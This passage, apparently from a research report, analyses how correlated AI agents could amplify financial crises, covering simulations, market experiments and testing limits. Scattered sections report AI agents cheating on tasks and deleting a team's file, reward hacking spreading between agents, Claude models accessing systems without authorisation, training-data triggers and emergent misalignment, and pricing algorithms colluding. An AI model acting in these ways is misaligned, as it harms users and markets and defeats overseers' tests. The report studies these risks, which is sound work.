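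The false comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value. The experiment therefore tests both whether agents believe false news and whether they follow instructions in it. Real news reports rarely agree this completely, except perhaps during a panic or when an attacker controls the source.

Even so, the two markets used similar agents and had opposite outcomes. Correlation measured in calm conditions does not show whether correlation will help or harm in a crisis, and it may not even show how high it will be. Ross and colleagues divide the leftover behaviour into parts that come from the model's training, from circumstances all agents share, and from the individual agent. Suppose these parts have variances of 3, 2 and 5. Two copies of one model share the first two parts, so their correlation is (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. Two different models share only the circumstances, so their correlation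 is 2/10 = 0.2. If a false report then reaches every agent and raises the variance from shared circumstances from 2 to 12, the total variance rises to 20. The correlations rise to 15/20 = 0.75 for copies and 12/20 = 0.6 for different models. For a group in which every agent runs on a different model, the risk floor rises from 2 to 12.

Averages can also hide rare days when all the agents fail. For example, 1,000 agents might each fail independently on 1% of ordinary days and all fail together on one day in 1,000. Over a very long record, r would be only about 0.09 and the effective number about 11, which sounds tolerable. Someone who watched for a single year would have a 69% chance of seeing no joint failure, and in that case would measure a correlation close to zero.

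A forecaster should look for tests that gave many agents the same false or alarming information, and check how strongly the agents' responses correlated and in which direction they moved. Correlation measured in routine use is at best a lower limit on the correlation in a crisis.

### Shared rules around different models

Agents can hold similar opinions without all selling at once. Kohli's simulation of savings agents shows the difference. Each client's agent runs on one company's model and has opinions about 20 large US shares. Some of the variation in these opinions is common to all models, some is specific to one company's model, and some is personal to the client. The average correlation between two agents' opinions is

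r = (1 − h) × [c + (1 − c)H],

where h is the personal part of the variation and c is the fraction of the rest that all models have in common. H is the chance that two agents picked at random use the same supplier. One company had 80.5% of the world's chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With h = 0.4 and c = 0.48, r comes to 0.49, so the agents count as about 2.0 decision-makers however many clients they serve. If no two agents shared a supplier, the number would rise only to 3.5.

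This result does not independently confirm the work of Ross and colleagues, because Kohli took the value of c from their risk floor. It also depends heavily on h, which Kohli had no measurement of. If agents mostly reflected their clients' own circumstances, so that h was 0.9, the same formula would give about 12.

Although there were only two effective decision-makers, the whole market did not lurch when the agents changed which shares they favoured. The agents favoured similar shares, so their clients crowded into and out of the same ones. The total amount invested stayed almost unchanged, because an agent that starts to favour one share usually sells others to pay for it.

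The market-wide selling came from automatic risk rules. Half of the agents reduced their clients' holdings whenever recent volatility went above a target. Three in ten halved a client's risky holdings once the portfolio was 15% below its previous peak. All of them checked every day, used the same measure of volatility and traded immediately. Clients also consulted their agents more often after big price moves, which concentrated trading further. Apart from the chat interface, this setup is very close to portfolio insurance, and Kohli compares the selling with the 1987 crash.

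Kohli's main measure is a tail loss, the five-day fall caused by the agents that is so large that only 1% of five-day periods are worse. It was about 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. These losses were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those from a traditional automated adviser that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Kohli then tried several remedies, with agents managing 5% of the market:

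| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers in place of the current mix | No measurable change |
| More personal advice (h = 0.8) | 6% larger |
| Spreading each trade over five days | 24% smaller |
| Giving clients' risk rules different limits and settings | 52% smaller |
| Capping the agents' share of a day's trading once it gets too high | 35% smaller |
| The last three changes together | 63% smaller |

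In the combined version, the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days, compared with 14.6% when it was used alone. The combination still cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% when Kohli varied other assumptions, such as how strongly trades move prices.

The best remedy depended on the rule. For agents that sold when volatility rose, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65%, and slower trading cut it by 19%. For agents that sold after a loss, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference. A forecaster therefore needs to know which rules agents use and how many agents use each one.

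Kohli also replayed seven real market declines with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents had by far the largest effect in the 2020 crash, where they added about 8.6 percentage points to a fall of 39.7%. With the combined remedies, they added 2.5 points. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, the final low point was no deeper, because the agents had sold early and started buying again before the bottom.

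The agents barely changed the market's ordinary volatility, which was 19.5% a year without them and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so a calm record gives a forecaster little reassurance. Across 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, the concentration of suppliers did not help predict later tail losses. A measure based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices explained 56% of the differences in those losses.

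These results come from one independent researcher's model, and some of them follow from how Kohli built it. The simulated agents are rule-based. Their opinions are random numbers with a chosen correlation, and these normally shift each client's portfolio only slightly around a fixed mix. An agent therefore has little room to move everything into cash, as a real language model might after reading a frightening headline. If agents did that together, similar opinions could cause market-wide selling without any risk rule. The model also has no traders who anticipate the agents, and it covers the shares of only 20 large companies. Kohli assumed the agents' fraction of the market because no data yet exist on agent trading at that scale.

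The simulation shows that a shared rule can dominate even when models are very similar, but it is much weaker evidence that the similarity is harmless.

### Evidence that models differ

Some recent evidence points the other way. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was assigned to free storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates also differed widely between models from the same company, with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

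These models are not interchangeable. Rates as far apart as 0.8% and 62.8% limit how correlated their cheating can be. Even if the first model cheated only when the second did too, the correlation would be only about 0.07. But for two models that each cheat about 1% of the time, the rates allow anything from no correlation to a perfect one. If customers move to the better-behaved models, failures will become rarer, and forecasters will need results for each scenario because the published averages will no longer help show whether failures coincide. A harder test may also find cheating in more of the models. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

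Agents that behave differently alone may behave alike in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These agents cheated together because they were exposed to each other's work, so comparing written rules or testing the models separately would not reveal the correlation.

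However, contact does not always make agents alike. In the fund experiment described earlier, identical language models made different choices because they formed different beliefs about one another. Language models may also be less likely than people to follow a crowd, as Hansen and Lee (2025) found in a Federal Reserve experiment on investment decisions.

The economist Tyler Cowen goes further, arguing in a column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2023) that AI probably makes crashes less likely. He expected the number of base models to grow. Trading firms also have good reason to use different models, because a firm with the same model as everyone else will sell into panics and buy at temporary peaks. A firm that notices its competitors relying on a common model can profit by trading against them, which pushes prices back towards their proper level. Cowen saw the quick recovery from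 the 2010 flash crash as an example of this.

There are now thousands of models, as predicted, but this matters less than it seems because most chatbot users are with one company, and Kim and colleagues found that different models often share mistakes. The argument about incentives is stronger, at least for professional traders with money available, though even they can worsen a price move at first, as the traders who sold ahead of the insurers did in 1987. The argument also applies only where there is a market. If the agents at fifty power companies all misread the same sensor data, nobody makes money by taking the opposite side. Most of the systems in Christiano's scenario also lack such a market, so Cowen's case is more reassuring about share prices than about society's ability to recover.

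### What adding suppliers can do

The usual advice to an organisation that depends on one supplier is to find a second. This works best when one supplier's model goes wrong, a situation Kohli's simulation includes by making that supplier's agents wrongly pessimistic for five days. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when the supplier served 80% of agents, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal suppliers. Having more suppliers would also reduce the effect of one company's outage or faulty update, as long as the suppliers do not depend on the same cloud provider.

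When the false pessimism reached every supplier's agents, the fall was about 1.2% with the current mix of suppliers and 1.3% with ten equal suppliers, so supplier variety gave no protection against this shared trigger.

Mistakes that come from training fall in between. In the tests by Begin and colleagues, switching from copies of one model to different models raised the effective number for ten agents from 1.4 to 2.2, but with r = 0.40, adding more models could not raise it above 2.5.

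Suppose a main system and its backup each fail in 1% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail in one case in 10,000. If their correlation is 0.4, both fail in about 41 cases in 10,000, so the backup fails in about four of every ten cases where the main system does. An organisation can check for this by running both systems on the same difficult cases, including past incidents, and counting the joint failures, which is a better test than looking at who supplied each system.

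Competition may also reduce variety. Ross and colleagues point out that each organisation has an incentive to choose the most capable model it can get, even if everyone would be safer with a wider mixture of models. Cowen's trading firms are an exception because they earn money from being different, which a hospital or a payments company usually does not.

When an organisation reports that it uses several suppliers, a forecaster can lower the estimated chance that one supplier's failure will disable it. The estimated chance that a war, a false report or a cyberattack that reaches every supplier will disable it should change much less. The forecaster should also ask which automatic rules the software around the agents applies, and whether other organisations use the same settings. Ten savings agents from ten suppliers could still sell one after another, as the ten simple programs did, if each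 runs inside software that sells everything after a 5% fall.

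## Checking how agents behave in unfamiliar conditions

A common way to test a trading system is to feed it the prices from a past crash and see what it does. Kohli did this with seven market declines, and the method suited the simulation because its agents followed fixed risk rules. Replaying a past crash gives much weaker evidence about an agent that runs on a language model.

### What a replay can establish

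If a tester replays the prices of 19 October 1987 through the program that sells after a 5% fall, it will sell at the same minute in every run. One successful replay confirms that the software follows its rule, and anyone can then use the rule to work out how the program would respond to prices that have never occurred.

A tester can replay recorded prices to confirm how much a rule sells for each 1% fall, but those prices do not react to the program's own sales. To find out how far the sales push the price down, the tester needs a simulated market that responds to them.

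An agent told to "protect this client's savings" might hold its shares throughout the same replay. That is one response to one set of inputs, and several things could make the agent respond differently next time.

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so identical inputs can lead to different decisions, and testers cannot always control this. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) could fix the randomness for models they ran themselves, but OpenAI promised only mostly repeatable output and Google's service did not let them fix the randomness at all. Repeating a test helps, but even 100 replays without a sale do not rule out a 3% chance of selling in each run, because an agent with that chance would still make no sales in 100 replays about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰).

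Wording and context are harder to test because nobody can list all the variations. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which Claude estimated the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst. Its estimates were lower when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, but not when the user named Google or OpenAI instead. A tester who left out the user's plans would have missed this. If the developer trains the model further, all earlier results describe a version that is no longer in use.

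A model tested on a famous crash has probably read about it. Saxena and colleagues rebuilt a market experiment from 2008 and asked 15 models to identify it from the instructions. Four could, and a fifth knew the main result. None simply copied the recorded outcome, but the crashes of 1987 and 2010 are much better known than an academic experiment. An agent that recognises the afternoon of 6 May 2010 has good reason to hold rather than sell, because the price recovered within the hour. Testers can change the names, dates and prices, but then they are no longer replaying the event. Anthropic (2026) instead used invented scenarios to look for misbehaviour in models from six developers.

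Invented scenarios are simulations, and a model can be wrong about whether it is in one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Being told that a scenario is a test is therefore another input that may affect a model's response, although these cases do not show what the models would have done with accurate instructions.

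### The Federal Reserve experiment

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino published in 2009. The original participants, 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, traded in groups of eight. The asset they traded was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader could receive a private signal, white for the high value and blue for the low one, that was right 70% of the time.

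In every round, each trader decided what to do at the current price if their signal was white and if it was blue. A computer then picked one trader, showed that trader their signal and carried out the matching decision. The others saw the trade but not the signal, and the price moved to reflect the trade. There were eight rounds, so everyone traded once.

In the first of two main versions, everyone knew that the asset's value had changed, and the price adjusted fully to each trade. Traders then did best by following their own signals. In the second, the price-setter assumed only a 15% chance that the value had changed, so the price moved very little. After several purchases, the asset could still be cheap even for a trader with a bad signal, who would then do best by following the crowd.

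Hansen and Lee gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They called a decision rational if the trader would buy on the good signal and sell on the bad one. By that measure the models were rational in 61% of cases in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models traded in the same direction whatever their signal in 9% and 0% of cases. The professionals did so in 19% and 12%, which the paper rounds to about 20%. (Economists call this an information cascade. It involves people ignoring what they know, and it can happen without any automatic response.)

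These figures flatter the models, because "rational" here means only that a trader used its own signal. Most of the models' written explanations ignored the earlier trades. They put the asset's value at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, whatever had happened before. In one session the price had dropped to 15.52 after a run of sales, and two agents chose to buy even on a bad signal because 30 is more than 15.52. But the price already reflected the other traders' sales. Combining it with a bad signal gives a value of

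100 × (0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 7,

so the agents were willing to pay about twice what the asset was worth.

The agents therefore resisted the crowd partly because they failed to learn from it. In the second version, following the crowd would have been the best choice in 37% of decisions, but they never did. When Hansen and Lee added a line to the instructions saying when following the crowd was profitable, the models did so in 47% of decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units. The rate varied by model, from 75% for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 to zero for Nova Pro. A firm that wants its agents to make money would probably give them similar guidance, so herding may be more common in real use.

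Changing the colours produced the result that matters most for unfamiliar conditions. When green was the good signal and red the bad one, the models behaved much as they had with white and blue. Hansen and Lee then made red the good signal and green the bad one, and stated this clearly in the instructions. The table shows the percentage of rational decisions.

| Model | First version: white and blue | First version: red good, green bad | Second version: white and blue | Second version: red good, green bad |
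|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 17% | 100% | 3% |
| Nova Pro | 38% | 1% | 89% | 100% |
| Average | 61% | 20% | 97% | 51% |

Claude 3.5 sold on every good signal and bought on every bad one. Llama 3 often bought on both. In the first version, Nova Pro mostly acted on one signal and did nothing on the other. Only Claude 3.7 handled both versions. It was also the only model set to reason at length before answering.

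It would have been hard to predict that colour was the weak point. In the second version, Hansen and Lee also gave the models different personalities and made the reward worthless, then enormous, but the rational share stayed above 93% every time.

Familiar signals can also change their meaning in a real crisis. Heavy trading usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but it didn't in the 2010 flash crash, when the program that sold 9% of volume was running. Fixed rules can therefore fail too when a signal reverses. But anyone who knew the 9% rule could have predicted how the program would respond to misleading volume, whereas the white and blue results gave no hint of which models would fail with red and green, or how. The experiment was gentler than a crisis in one respect, since the models received clear notice of the change.

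The four models were old by late 2026. Hansen and Lee (2026) kept the same four in a revised draft, reported the same result for the reversed colours, and warned that the findings may not predict how later models behave. The revision adds simulations of longer markets, in which prices approached the true value faster with AI traders than with human ones. When the AI traders had advice about following the crowd, a few markets settled on the wrong price because the first trades were based on wrong signals.

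Claude 3.7's result suggests that newer models would handle the colours well, so the percentages are of little use for predicting how current agents behave. The method is still useful because a tester can reverse the meaning of a signal the agent relies on and see whether the agent notices.

### Fifteen models in one simulated market

The experiment by Saxena and colleagues covers more models, some of them much newer. In each market, six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts also set the price:

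price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate on cash. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60 and the forecasts are correct, which makes 60 the asset's proper value. But if the average forecast rises by 10, the price rises by about 9.5. Optimism therefore comes close to confirming itself, and agents that expect a rise to continue can drive the price far above 60. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. In the original study, five of six human groups produced one.

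When all six agents ran on the same model, five of the 15 models produced bubbles, four of them in every run and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs. Three kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but their prices wandered or stayed slightly wrong, and most of their forecasts were biased.

OpenAI had models in all three groups. Its o3-mini took the price above 900 on average, its GPT-4.1 fluctuated around 60, and its GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to 60. A model's supplier is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave, and a newer version from the same supplier may behave quite differently. Settings also matter, since Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in every run with its reasoning mode on but did not produce them with it off.

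Behaviour also does not improve steadily with ability. Most bubbles came from models of middling ability that were willing to make bold forecasts. Weaker models could not extrapolate a trend well enough to start a bubble, and the strongest worked out the proper value. Replacing a weak model with a better one could therefore make an organisation's market less stable, and a further upgrade could stabilise it again.

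Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. In earlier markets made up of copies of a single model, two of the six had always produced bubbles and four never had. Over 50 runs of the mixed market, 52% produced a bubble, 30% stayed calm and 18% were volatile without a bubble. In 12% of runs, the market was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and a bubble came later, so even a long quiet trial could have misled an observer.

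Some models changed their behaviour depending on which other models were in the market. Google's Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in every market made up only of its own copies. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, it started at 60 and then followed the trend, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and the bubbles took longer to form.

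The experiment used a simple market with no outside news, and only one mixture gave such varied results. Markets of five Qwen3-14B agents and one other model produced a bubble every time. Still, the experiment gives a forecaster three things to check about any reassuring test: whether it used the deployed system's model and version, whether it used the same settings, and whether its other agents resembled those the system will meet. The third is the hardest to satisfy, because an organisation does not choose its competitors' agents and may not know which models they use.

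### Narrow training with broad effects

When a programmer changes a selling limit from 5% to 7%, a reviewer can compare the two versions and see that only that line changed. The new limit may still interact badly with somebody else's rule, as happened with the booksellers' programs.

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, offers no such assurance. It adjusts many internal values until the model reproduces a set of examples, and those values also affect its answers on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on deliberately insecure computer code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under a range of other conditions, including in models trained to reason. Quanta Magazine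 (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London also produced it by training models on risky financial advice, which caused it more often than insecure code did.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) suggests that training a model to misbehave on one subject tends to make it misbehave generally because general misbehaviour fits the examples better and is more stable. A model can learn to misbehave on one subject only, but this takes an extra penalty during training for departing from its original answers.

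Inspecting the training data is only a partial safeguard. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misbehave broadly.

The effect of a batch of data can also depend on what developers add to it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model, instructed to answer only in German, had written for a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. The researchers attribute this to the contrast with the ordinary examples, which ties the habit to the name. The same pattern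 appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly.

A tester would have judged the first 5,000 lists harmless if they had tested only those, and would have found nothing wrong with the final model without mentioning Michael. The experiments used small models, so how often this happens in leading systems is unknown. If it does happen there, the trigger could be something that appears in a crisis but seldom in a test.

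An update can also invalidate an earlier test result. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes models that pass every test of their outputs and then become misaligned after a single harmless-looking update. The paper produced such models on purpose and does not claim that ordinary training produces them. Finding which examples made a model worse is still a research problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) approaches it by checking whether the suspect examples and the harmful answers pull the model's internal values in the same direction.

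OpenAI found internal patterns that become more active in misaligned models, and reversed the misalignment with a small amount of further training, even on unrelated data. Evans thinks narrow training in good behaviour may spread in the same way. Both remedies depend on the developer noticing the problem, and an update to a model changes every agent that uses it at once. It is therefore worth asking whether a supplier repeats all its tests after each update, including those for unfamiliar conditions.

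### Whether reliability falls in a crisis

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI is least reliable when people need it most. In their account, institutions begin by giving AI simple, repetitive tasks. It does these well, so they trust it with more important ones, until it is making decisions that matter in a crisis. But a system that learns from past data has few crises to learn from, and each differs from the last in its details. It also cannot learn from those data how governments and central banks will respond next time, since officials keep their intentions vague and often do not yet know what they will do.

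The problem would barely show in an agent's average record. Suppose an agent makes the right decision on 99% of ordinary days and 70% of crisis days, and one day in 500 is a crisis. Its overall record is 98.9%, almost the same as if it handled every crisis correctly.

The argument is strongest for systems that learn mainly from market prices. Language models are also trained on histories of earlier crises, and Danielsson and Uthemann themselves say that the same three weaknesses underlie every crisis: too much borrowing, a rush for safe and easily sold assets, and poor information about who is exposed. A model that has learned this pattern might recognise a new crisis even if the details are unfamiliar. Human traders have no experience of the next crisis either, so a fall in the agent's reliability does not by itself make it worse than the people or rules it replaces.

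A general reasoner may also handle a case that nobody considered when writing a rule. The 2010 program kept selling as buy orders disappeared because its rule was based only on volume. An agent with the same job could have noticed the missing buyers and waited. A better rule could also have paused the selling, but only if someone had thought of the situation beforehand. In 1987, the human trader at Leland's firm departed from the model and held back orders that the formula required.

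The experiments support both sides. Claude 3.7 coped with the reversed colours, but Claude 3.5 did not. Gemini 3 Flash detected that its usual forecasts were failing and found a more profitable method, but its success made the bubbles sharper, so a good decision for one client may be bad for the market. Greater ability does not reliably protect an agent either. Of the three models that Ross and colleagues exposed to false comments, the most capable was the most easily misled.

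None of this measures how current agents would perform in a real financial crisis, let alone a war or a power grid failure. Danielsson and Uthemann give good reason to distrust agents' record in ordinary conditions, but not enough to assume that agents will do worse than fixed rules. This is a reason for forecasts to include a wider range of possible behaviour in a crisis, including agents stopping a cascade that fixed rules would have continued.

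## Checking whether agents act on what they expect others to do

In 1987, portfolio insurers used formulas that turned prices into orders. Some traders predicted those orders and sold ahead of them, but the formulas could not predict what the traders would do. A learned agent might be able to, so a forecaster has to find out whether agents make such predictions and, if they do, whether the predictions lead them to act together or to diverge.

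### A run on a fund

Suppose 50 people each own one share of a mutual fund, and 30 of them are free to leave today. Anyone who leaves receives $1. To raise each dollar the fund has to sell $1.25 of its investments, because it is selling in a hurry. That loss falls on the people who stay, who share whatever remains once the investments have paid off. If W people leave, each person who stays receives

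(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ dollars,

where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the numbers that Anand and colleagues used in their experiment with AI investors.

When θ = 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves, compared with $1 for leaving. If all 29 others who are free to leave do so, staying pays about 79 cents. The two choices are equally good when exactly 20 others leave, so an investor should stay if they expect fewer than 20 departures and leave if they expect more. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that each party gains more from an action when others take it too.

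When θ is below 0.5, leaving is better even if everyone else stays, and when it is above roughly 0.77, staying is better even if everyone else leaves. In between, the fund can settle with everyone staying or everyone leaving, because in either case nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

A program that sells when the price falls 5% cannot represent this choice. Its only input is the price, and in the example θ is 0.6 whether the investor should stay or leave. The right choice depends on W, which is still in the future when the investor decides. A programmer could add a rule based on how many people have left so far, but that would count only past departures. The programmer could also build in a prediction, such as "leave at 3%, because the others leave at 5%", which works until the others change their rule.

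The feedback formula T = s / (1 − g) has the same gap, because it gives no fall without an initial shock s. But in the fund, a rumour that 25 people are about to leave can start a run while θ stays at 0.6. A believable report that everyone is staying can stop a run that would have continued under a price rule.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's model

Danielsson and Uthemann use a simpler version of this problem to work out what changes when some of the traders are AI agents. Each trader either runs, which pays 0, or stays. Staying costs c, for example the cost of financing a position, and brings in b if there is no crisis, where b is larger than c. So staying pays b − c if there is no crisis and −c if there is one. (This c is unrelated to the one in Kohli's formula.) A crisis happens when the share of traders who run reaches the market's resilience, a number between 0 and 1.

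Nobody sees the resilience exactly. Each trader gets a slightly inaccurate reading of it and runs if the reading is below some cutoff. Now consider a trader whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff. This trader cannot tell whether most of the others have higher or lower readings, so every possible share of runners looks equally likely. If the resilience is 0.3, the chance that fewer than 30% run is 0.3. More generally, the chance of avoiding a crisis equals the resilience, and staying pays on average

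b × resilience − c.

This is zero when resilience is c/b. A market suffers a run below that level but not above it.

Next, let m be the share of traders that are AI agents, and assume that they always get out when they try. People are slower, and a person who tries to leave gets out in time with probability p. If everyone tries, the share that gets out is (1 − m)p + m. Only successful exits weaken the market, so the critical level is multiplied by that share:

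critical resilience = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m].

With c/b = 0.5 and p = 0.6, the critical resilience is 0.30 in a market with no AI agents, 0.40 when half the traders are agents, and 0.50 when all of them are. If a market's resilience were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% to 50%.

In the model, more accurate private readings don't change the critical level, but they make the response closer to all or nothing. Suppose the critical level is 0.50 and readings can be wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. At a true resilience of 0.52, 30% of traders run, and at 0.48, 70% do. If readings are wrong by at most 0.01, nobody runs in the first case and everyone does in the second. When public information is precise compared with the private readings, the same market can either stay calm or have a run, and the public information may determine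 which happens. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI agents to rely heavily on shared data, and warn that a small amount of coordinated false information could then start a run.

The rise from 0.30 to 0.50 comes entirely from the assumption that agents always get out and people often fail to. If p is 1, m drops out of the formula. A market made up only of people whose exits succeed 80% of the time has the same critical level, 0.40, as the market that is half AI, so a faster trading app for human investors would do as much damage. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish AI from the high-frequency programs of 2010, which had narrow objectives, usually within a single security or a few closely related ones. An AI system can weigh several markets at once and adapt to the other participants. This distinction is reasonable, but the formula does not include it.

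The assumption that every agent gets out is also least plausible in the cases that matter most, when agents make up most of a market and all try to leave at once. Every seller needs a buyer, as the insurers found in 1987, so many agents will fail to get out, however fast they are. A forecaster can allow for this by replacing the last m in the formula with mq, where q is an agent's chance of getting out. If q falls to 0.6, the same as for people, the critical level goes back to 0.30 whatever the share of agents.

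The other conclusions depend on the agents being rational and well informed. Each trader in the model works out the best response to the others and assumes they do the same. Runs become more complete only if agents also read the market more accurately than people do, and Danielsson and Uthemann accept that this advantage may not hold in crises unlike earlier ones. Experiments can show how far real agents depart from this ideal.

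### What learners and language models did in the same fund

Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI in the fund with 50 shares. In one set of runs, the 30 investors who could leave were Q-learners, which practised for 500,000 rounds. In another, they were separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The copies received the same instructions, including the payoff formula, and decided only once. A second language model then extracted from each copy's reasoning what that copy expected the others to do.

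In the first version, the fund never defaulted. The Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. A person who expected each of the others to decide by coin toss would choose the same cutoff. The Q-learners had no such expectation and reached that cutoff from their payoffs alone.

The second version added a risk of default. The fund's investments returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. The language models did, but the Q-learners left the fund even when the economy was strong.

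The arithmetic for one learner shows why. At θ = 0.8, staying is worth $1.60 on average if everyone stays. The learners gave their newest experience a weight of 0.1, so each default cut the estimated value of staying by a tenth. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate from $1.60 to $0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. That happens only about once in 3,000 sets of five rounds, but training lasted many rounds. The hot stove effect then keeps the learner from correcting its estimate, and when it leaves, staying becomes worse for everyone else.

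Smaller losses reduced the problem. When a default still paid 0.75, with the average return unchanged, the learners no longer left in conditions where staying was better whatever the others did. But Anand and colleagues expect even small losses to lower the estimate over a long enough period.

The language models had a different difficulty. They did the arithmetic correctly, putting the break-even point at 20 departures when θ = 0.6. But an investor who knows the break-even point still has to predict whether departures will exceed it. At θ = 0.55, some copies stayed because they expected the others to choose the outcome that was best for everybody. Some left because they expected the others to play safe, some because they treated each investor as equally likely to go or stay, and some because they wanted to avoid the worst case. Each line of reasoning was defensible, and the instructions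 did not favour any of them.

In a third version, each investor got its own reading of θ, which could be wrong by up to 0.05, and knew that the others had different readings. All 30 language models now formed the same belief, that the others would leave if their readings were below a certain cutoff. In one run at θ = 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, this time because their readings differed. The Q-learners did worse with noisy readings, as more of them left than the theory predicts and the split persisted.

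| Investors | When they left the fund |
|---|---|
| Rational investors who know θ, in theory | All below 0.5, none above about 0.77, either all or none in between |
| Q-learners, no defaults | All below about 0.56, none above |
| Q-learners, defaults possible | Nearly all below about 0.85 |
| Language models that know θ | All below 0.5, none above about 0.77, a mixture in between |
| Language models with their own noisy readings | Most below about 0.57, few above |

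The shared belief made the language models easier to predict, but it did not prevent harmful runs. Between 0.5 and 0.57, most of the models left the fund even though everyone would have earned more by staying.

These results fit Danielsson and Uthemann's model only in part. The model implies that agents with exact, shared information will all run or all stay, but the language models did neither. They followed the theory more closely when their information was private and less exact. However, the shared information was about the economy. The experiment did not test a headline reporting that other investors are leaving, which might align agents' beliefs much faster.

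The third version also calls for caution because its instructions read like a textbook problem, and some copies identified it as a "global game", the name economists give to this kind of model. Agents reading ordinary news would get no such hint. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement when the instructions do not explain how the readings work. They also found that more copies stayed in a version of the first game that did not mention funds or money, possibly because talk of money brings out a caution that the model acquired in training. The study covers one language model, and copies of another might settle on a common expectation, or a different one.

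A single forecast for "AI investors" would miss these differences. Q-learners that have experienced defaults threaten a healthy fund, and smaller losses would help them. Language models mainly threaten a fund in the middle range, and information about how the others are likely to decide helps them. A mixed group could behave differently from either. Suppose 15 of the 30 investors are Q-learners that leave in almost any conditions. At θ = 0.7, the break-even point is nearly 27 departures, so language models that foresaw the Q-learners leaving would still do best to stay. At θ = 0.55, it is about 13, so the Q-learners' departures would make leaving the best choice for the language models too, and the fund would empty. Nobody has run that experiment, and Anand and colleagues list mixed groups as a subject for later work. They also want regulators to collect data on which kinds of AI are used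 by investors, which a forecaster would need to make the same calculation for a real market.

### Cooperation without communication

When defaults were possible, long practice in the fund left the Q-learners worse off. In other settings, algorithms that meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate, sometimes at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learners set prices for competing firms. The learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others responded with a period of low prices and then gradually returned to high ones.

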